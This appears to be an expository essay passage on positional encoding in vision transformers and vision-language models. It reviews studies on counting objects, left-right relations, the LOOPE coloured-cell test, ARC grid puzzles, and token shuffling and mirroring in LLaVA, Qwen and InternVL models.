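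Now suppose each object is a dot that fits inside one patch. Attention can then count the objects with a simple tally. One head gives all 16 patches equal weight, and each patch has the value 1 if it contains a dot and 0 if it doesn't. With three dots, the head outputs 3/16, which a later layer can multiply by 16 to get the count. Position is irrelevant because the result doesn't depend on which patches contain the dots.

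Objects larger than a patch are not always hard to count either. The dark square is hard to count because its edges coincide with the patch borders, so its four patches look like any other dark patches. If the same square lies half a patch off the grid, it covers 3×3 patches: one fully dark, four half-dark and four quarter-dark. Four separate small squares, each half a patch off the grid, produce 16 quarter-dark patches. The two bags of patches now differ, and dividing the number of quarter-dark patches by four gives the number of squares.

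This also works for more complicated shapes with right angles and no holes, because their outward corners always outnumber their inward ones by four. A network could therefore count such objects without position information, as long as each corner falls inside a patch. Larger patches can also help, because they may contain whole objects. If all objects have the same known size, the network could count them from the total dark area alone.

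### Left and right

Shrinking each object to fit in one patch makes counting easy without position information, but it doesn't help with spatial relations. On a plain background, a cup in one patch and a plate in another pose the same problem as the red and blue patches earlier. A single patch shows the relation only if it contains both objects.

The positional signal also has to encode direction. If attention depends on the distance between patches but not on direction, reversing the order of the columns preserves every distance, so the class score does not change, by the same reasoning as in the permutation argument. The network could then learn whether the cup is near the plate, but not whether it is to the plate's left. Rotary encoding can distinguish left from right because the sine term in its attention score changes sign when the offset is reversed.

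### What counting studies have varied

The available counting studies change many parts of their models, but none isolates the positional signal. *CounTR* (2022) presents a transformer that counts objects of any kind and tests the effects of data augmentation, pretraining and the number of example objects. *Vision Transformer Off-the-Shelf* (2023) gave a ViT information about the size of the example objects, which lowered its average counting error by 14%. Size information would help a model that counts by measuring area, but it could also help models that count in other ways.

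More recent work looks inside vision-language models, which pass an image through an encoder, usually a ViT, and feed the tokens to a language model. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on images with up to 49 stones, which it counted perfectly. When the researchers hid the tokens of one to four black stones from the language model, the count almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. A model that tallied stones without using position would produce this result, but so would one that first used position to group patches into objects and then counted the groups.

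*Counting Circuits* (2026) traced where a model holds the count by copying hidden states from its run on one image into its run on another. Copying the hidden states of the image tokens changed the answer up to about layer 15 of the language model, after which the last token of the prompt mattered more. This shows where the model holds the count, but not how it arrived at it. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) changed how strongly the language model attends to image tokens, and also left position information unchanged.

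*Getting to the Point* (2026) gives the best hint that location helps. It trained models to point at each object before counting, and adding up the points gave the highest accuracy. Knowing where an object is could keep a model from counting it twice, but the coordinates also serve as extra training targets, and a similar coordinate loss helped classifiers that had no position embeddings.

A direct test would train the same ViT with and without a positional signal on three kinds of image: dots inside single patches, squares aligned with the patch borders, and squares shifted half a patch from those borders. The number of dark pixels would have to vary independently of the count, and the network could not use padded convolutions or overlapping patches. Without the positional signal, the network should learn to count the dots but fail on the aligned squares. The shifted squares would show whether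 the network learns to count squares by tallying their corners.

The experimenter would then permute the trained network's position embeddings and test it on dots again. Tallying the dots would still give the correct count, so any drop in accuracy would show that the network relies on position information the task doesn't require. Accuracy might also stay the same, since a network trained with position embeddings could learn to tally and ignore them.

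### Three coloured cells

Chowdhury, Rahman and Taki (2025), in *LOOPE*, built a test that can be solved only by using position. Each 224×224 image has one red, one green and one blue patch at random places in a 14×14 grid. Neighbouring patches share no colour information, so the network cannot infer from content which patches are adjacent.

The test has four parts. One asks whether red is closer to green or to blue. Another asks whether red, green and blue run clockwise or counterclockwise, which depends on the sign of

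$$\Delta=(x_g-x_r)(y_b-y_r)-(y_g-y_r)(x_b-x_r).$$

With red at (2, 3), green at (8, 3) and blue at (5, 9), the cross product of the vectors from red to green and from red to blue is 6×6 − 0×3 = 36. Swapping green and blue changes it to −36, although the patches are the same. The area part compares the areas under the lines from red to green and from red to blue. For the vector sum, the network must add the three sets of coordinates and decide whether both totals exceed 13.

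| Positional signal | Distance | Orientation | Area | Vector sum | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 53.1 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 59.4 |
| Learned embeddings | 85.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Sinusoidal, by list position | 90.9 | 94.9 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| Sinusoidal, by row and column | 83.6 | 60.0 | 72.6 | 92.3 | 77.1 |
| Fourier features | 93.1 | 96.7 | 92.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
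| LOOPE | 91.5 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Relative | 73.7 | 62.6 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 90.8 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 92.9 | 89.4 |

(LOOPE is a sinusoidal embedding that numbers the patches along a learned path through the grid.)

Chowdhury and colleagues contrast the gap of 30 to 35 points on their test with the 4 to 6 points typical of classification tests, and call their test a more sensitive diagnostic. The gap is 28.4 points with ordinary learned embeddings and 34.6 with the best encoding. Their own classification results vary more widely than 4 to 6 points. When they fine-tuned five pretrained networks on two photograph collections, learned embeddings added between 0 and 5.2 points in nine of the ten comparisons and 13.0 in the other.

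The network without position probably scored 59.4% by guessing, not by solving part of the task. Each distance or area comparison is true in a third of the images, so always answering "no" would be right 67% of the time. Orientation is split evenly, so either fixed answer would score 50%. For the vector sum, both totals exceed 13 in about 63% of random placements, so always answering "yes" would score about 63%. If the test scores each comparison as a separate yes-or-no question, the network without position does no better than fixed answers, as the permutation argument implies.

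The larger gap therefore comes from the task, because these images, unlike photographs, contain no other evidence to use when position is missing. The result confirms that networks can learn to use position embeddings when a task requires it, but it doesn't measure how much a network trained on photographs uses them.

Chowdhury and colleagues also conclude that absolute encodings are inherently better than relative ones, because sums of coordinates cannot be computed from differences. But the relative encoding did just as badly on distance and orientation, which can be computed from differences. Sinusoidal embeddings by row and column scored only 60.0% on orientation, even though they encode both coordinates of every patch. These failures suggest difficulties in training rather than missing information.

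### Puzzles on coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on grids of up to 30×30 coloured cells. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to reflect a shape or let coloured cells fall to the bottom.

Position matters more in grid puzzles than in photographs because the patches carry little other information. With ten colours and one cell per token, a ViT has only ten different patches, and without a positional signal its input amounts to a count of each colour. If it predicts an output colour for every cell, it must give all cells of the same colour the same prediction, so it could learn to turn every red cell blue but not to reflect a shape.

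In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small network for each of 400 puzzles, with a million generated examples per puzzle. An answer counted only if every cell was right. A standard ViT with learned embeddings for list positions solved 18% of test grids. It succeeded on a puzzle in which the number of colours in the input determines the direction of a diagonal line in the output, a rule that doesn't depend on where the input cells are.

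The standard ViT had a positional signal, but it suited these grids badly because their width varies and the network received them as a flattened list with the padding at the end. Counting from zero, cell 12 is in row 2 of a grid five cells wide but in row 1 of a grid ten cells wide. The cell below it comes five places later in the first list and ten places later in the second. A learned embedding for list position 12 therefore cannot represent a fixed location in the grid. Photograph classifiers don't have this problem because their grid always has the same width.

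Li and colleagues padded all grids to one size before flattening them, marked the ends of rows and grids with special tokens, and used sinusoidal embeddings for row and column. This raised the solve rate to 66%. They then added a learned balance between content and position, a distance-dependent attention bias, and an embedding that marks which object a cell belongs to, which together raised the rate to 75%. In a test on 100 puzzles, removing the attention bias from the full model lowered the solve rate by 18 points. The bias uses different slopes for cells before and after the current one in reading order, so it conveys some direction as well as distance.

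The jump from 18% to 66% overstates what two-dimensional embeddings contribute, because the padding and special tokens changed at the same time. Training was also short, with only one pass through the examples. On a sample of ten puzzles, the full model solved 73% of grids after a million examples but less than 1% after half a million, so a poor score may reflect too little training rather than an inadequate positional signal. With the other components held constant, networks with learned embeddings solved 40% of grids on ten puzzles and those with sinusoidal embeddings solved 72%, but this gap could also reflect a difference in learning speed.

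The relative weights of content and position are more suggestive. Training gave position the larger weight in eight of the ten puzzles. In the other two, where content had the larger weight, the network solved under 1% of the grids. The weights do not directly measure how much the network relies on each, since their effect also depends on the size of the vectors they multiply.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, object that networks trained on one puzzle at a time cannot solve new puzzles, the ability the benchmark is meant to test. They trained one ViT on 400 puzzles, then adapted it briefly to each new puzzle using that puzzle's few examples. In an early version with one cell per token, replacing one-dimensional positions with two-dimensional absolute embeddings, and then with two-dimensional rotary encoding, raised accuracy from 26.8% to 43.0% overall. In their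 best single network, returning to one-dimensional rotary encoding lowered accuracy only from 54.5% to 51.0%.

The loss is probably small because Hu and colleagues place every grid on a canvas of 32×32 patches. The patch directly below any other is then always 32 places later in the list, so even a one-dimensional position code can identify it. Each patch also covers a 2×2 block of cells, which shows some of the arrangement. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) later raised the 54.5% score to 56.6% by separating the tokens that hold the rule from those that hold the grid, a change unrelated to position.

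Every network in these comparisons has some positional signal, so the comparisons measure the benefit of a better signal over a worse one. It follows from the permutation argument that ARC requires some signal, at least for networks that treat each cell as a token.

### Shuffling tokens before the language model

Vision-language models have trouble with simple spatial questions even though they recognise the objects. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, suspected that the language model treats an image as a bag of tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, they shuffled the 576 image tokens between the encoder and the language model.

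| Benchmark | Original order (%) | Random order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA (questions about objects and relations) | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and relations) | 56.6 | 56.3 |

An answer can stay the same after this shuffle because the question doesn't need position. The encoder may also have already mixed position into each token, which then carries it to its new slot. Or the language model may not use the order, even though doing so would help. The shuffle alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

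Many of the questions don't need position. POPE, for example, tests whether an object is in the picture. The largest loss is on GQA, which has more questions about relations. On CV-Bench, the model's accuracy is already too low to fall much. Qi and colleagues also retrained LLaVA with all its image tokens averaged into one, and accuracy fell by at most 8.5%. They suggest that the benchmarks may not test spatial detail. But an average can still contain information about position. If each token combines an object with its place, the sum of "cup, left" and "plate, right" differs from the sum of "cup, right" and "plate, left".

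LLaVA's encoder adds position embeddings before its first layer, so its tokens can contain such combinations. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) notes that encoders of this type produce tokens that differ by location even for a uniform image. In a purely rotary encoder without extra tokens, the patches of a uniform image would all stay identical, because any weighted average of equal values is that same value. Position enters a rotary encoder's tokens only through what each patch gathers from different surroundings.

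The claim that the language model ignores order is harder to support. Qi and colleagues argue that the rotary encoding has little effect in the language model because the vectors of image tokens are ten to a thousand times longer than those of text tokens. But this kind of language model rescales every token before computing queries and keys, so the original length should not affect the attention scores directly. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the token, and a small addition hardly changes a long vector. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with shorter image-token vectors, accuracy on their synthetic spatial questions rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers raised it to 64.8%.

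Other evidence suggests that LLaVA's language model does use token order when other clues are missing. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that shuffling LLaVA's tokens sharply lowers its accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts.

### Mirroring position inside the encoder

Cui and colleagues edited one source of position information at a time in newer models. In the encoder, they replaced each patch's column $w$ with $W-1-w$, where $W$ is the number of columns, and left the pixels unchanged. This gave a patch at the left edge the position of one at the right edge. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they flipped the image itself. Separately, they mirrored the column numbers that the language model assigns to the tokens.

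| Left–right questions on CV-Bench (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original image | 90.1 | 93.2 | 72.1 |
| Original answer matches that for the flipped image | 8.6 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
| Answer with mirrored encoder matches that for the flipped image | 93.2 | 89.6 | 84.3 |
| Answer changes when the encoder is mirrored | 95.4 | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| Answer changes when the language model's positions are mirrored | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

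(The last two rows include only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the flipped image.)

Mirroring the columns in the encoder changed only 3–8% of answers to up–down questions. Moving the tokens to mirrored slots in the language model, while keeping each token's position number, changed at most 2.9% of left–right answers. These models are therefore indifferent to token order because the encoder has already supplied left–right information.

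Removing the column information from the encoder confirms that the models need it to answer left–right questions. In InternVL3-2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, left–right accuracy fell from 72–90% to 48–50%, about chance with two options. Up–down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points.

But with only two options, a confused model will also change many answers. To account for this, Cui and colleagues randomly permuted the columns. The share of answers that changed was 19–31 percentage points higher when the permutation reversed the order of the two objects than when it preserved it, so the answers tend to follow the objects' order in the encoder. Permutations that preserved the order still changed many answers, though. A four-option benchmark shows the direction of the changes more clearly. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 91% of the answers that changed under mirroring switched to the opposite side, compared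 with 3–12% under random permutations.

The table may also understate how much the language model's own positions matter. In Qwen2.5-VL, mirroring them changes no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians, which could hardly have affected the answers. InternVL3-2B provides a stronger test, with an average change of 0.32 radians. After the column information was removed from its encoder, mirroring both the order and the positions in the language model changed 30% of the remaining answers, though only 44 questions remained. When the encoder processed an image as two separate halves, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and the language model did use the order of the halves. It can evidently use order, but seldom needs to when the encoder processes the whole image at once.

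Experiments on image tokens also trace left-right information to the encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the left and right strips of image tokens reversed the model's answer. The information was spread across both background and object tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found directions in the language model's hidden states that encode an object's location, and positional encodings largely explain these directions.

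These models therefore don't fail at spatial questions simply because their tokens lack position information. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that spatial geometry can still be recovered from the tokens, but noted that this doesn't explain how the models reason about relations. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71–80% of Qi and colleagues' questions about where an object is in the image, but only 34–39% of those about where one object is relative to another. In most of the errors that Cui and colleagues examined in the newer models, the model gave the same relation whichever of the two objects the question was about. It may have found both objects but lost track of which one it was asked to locate.
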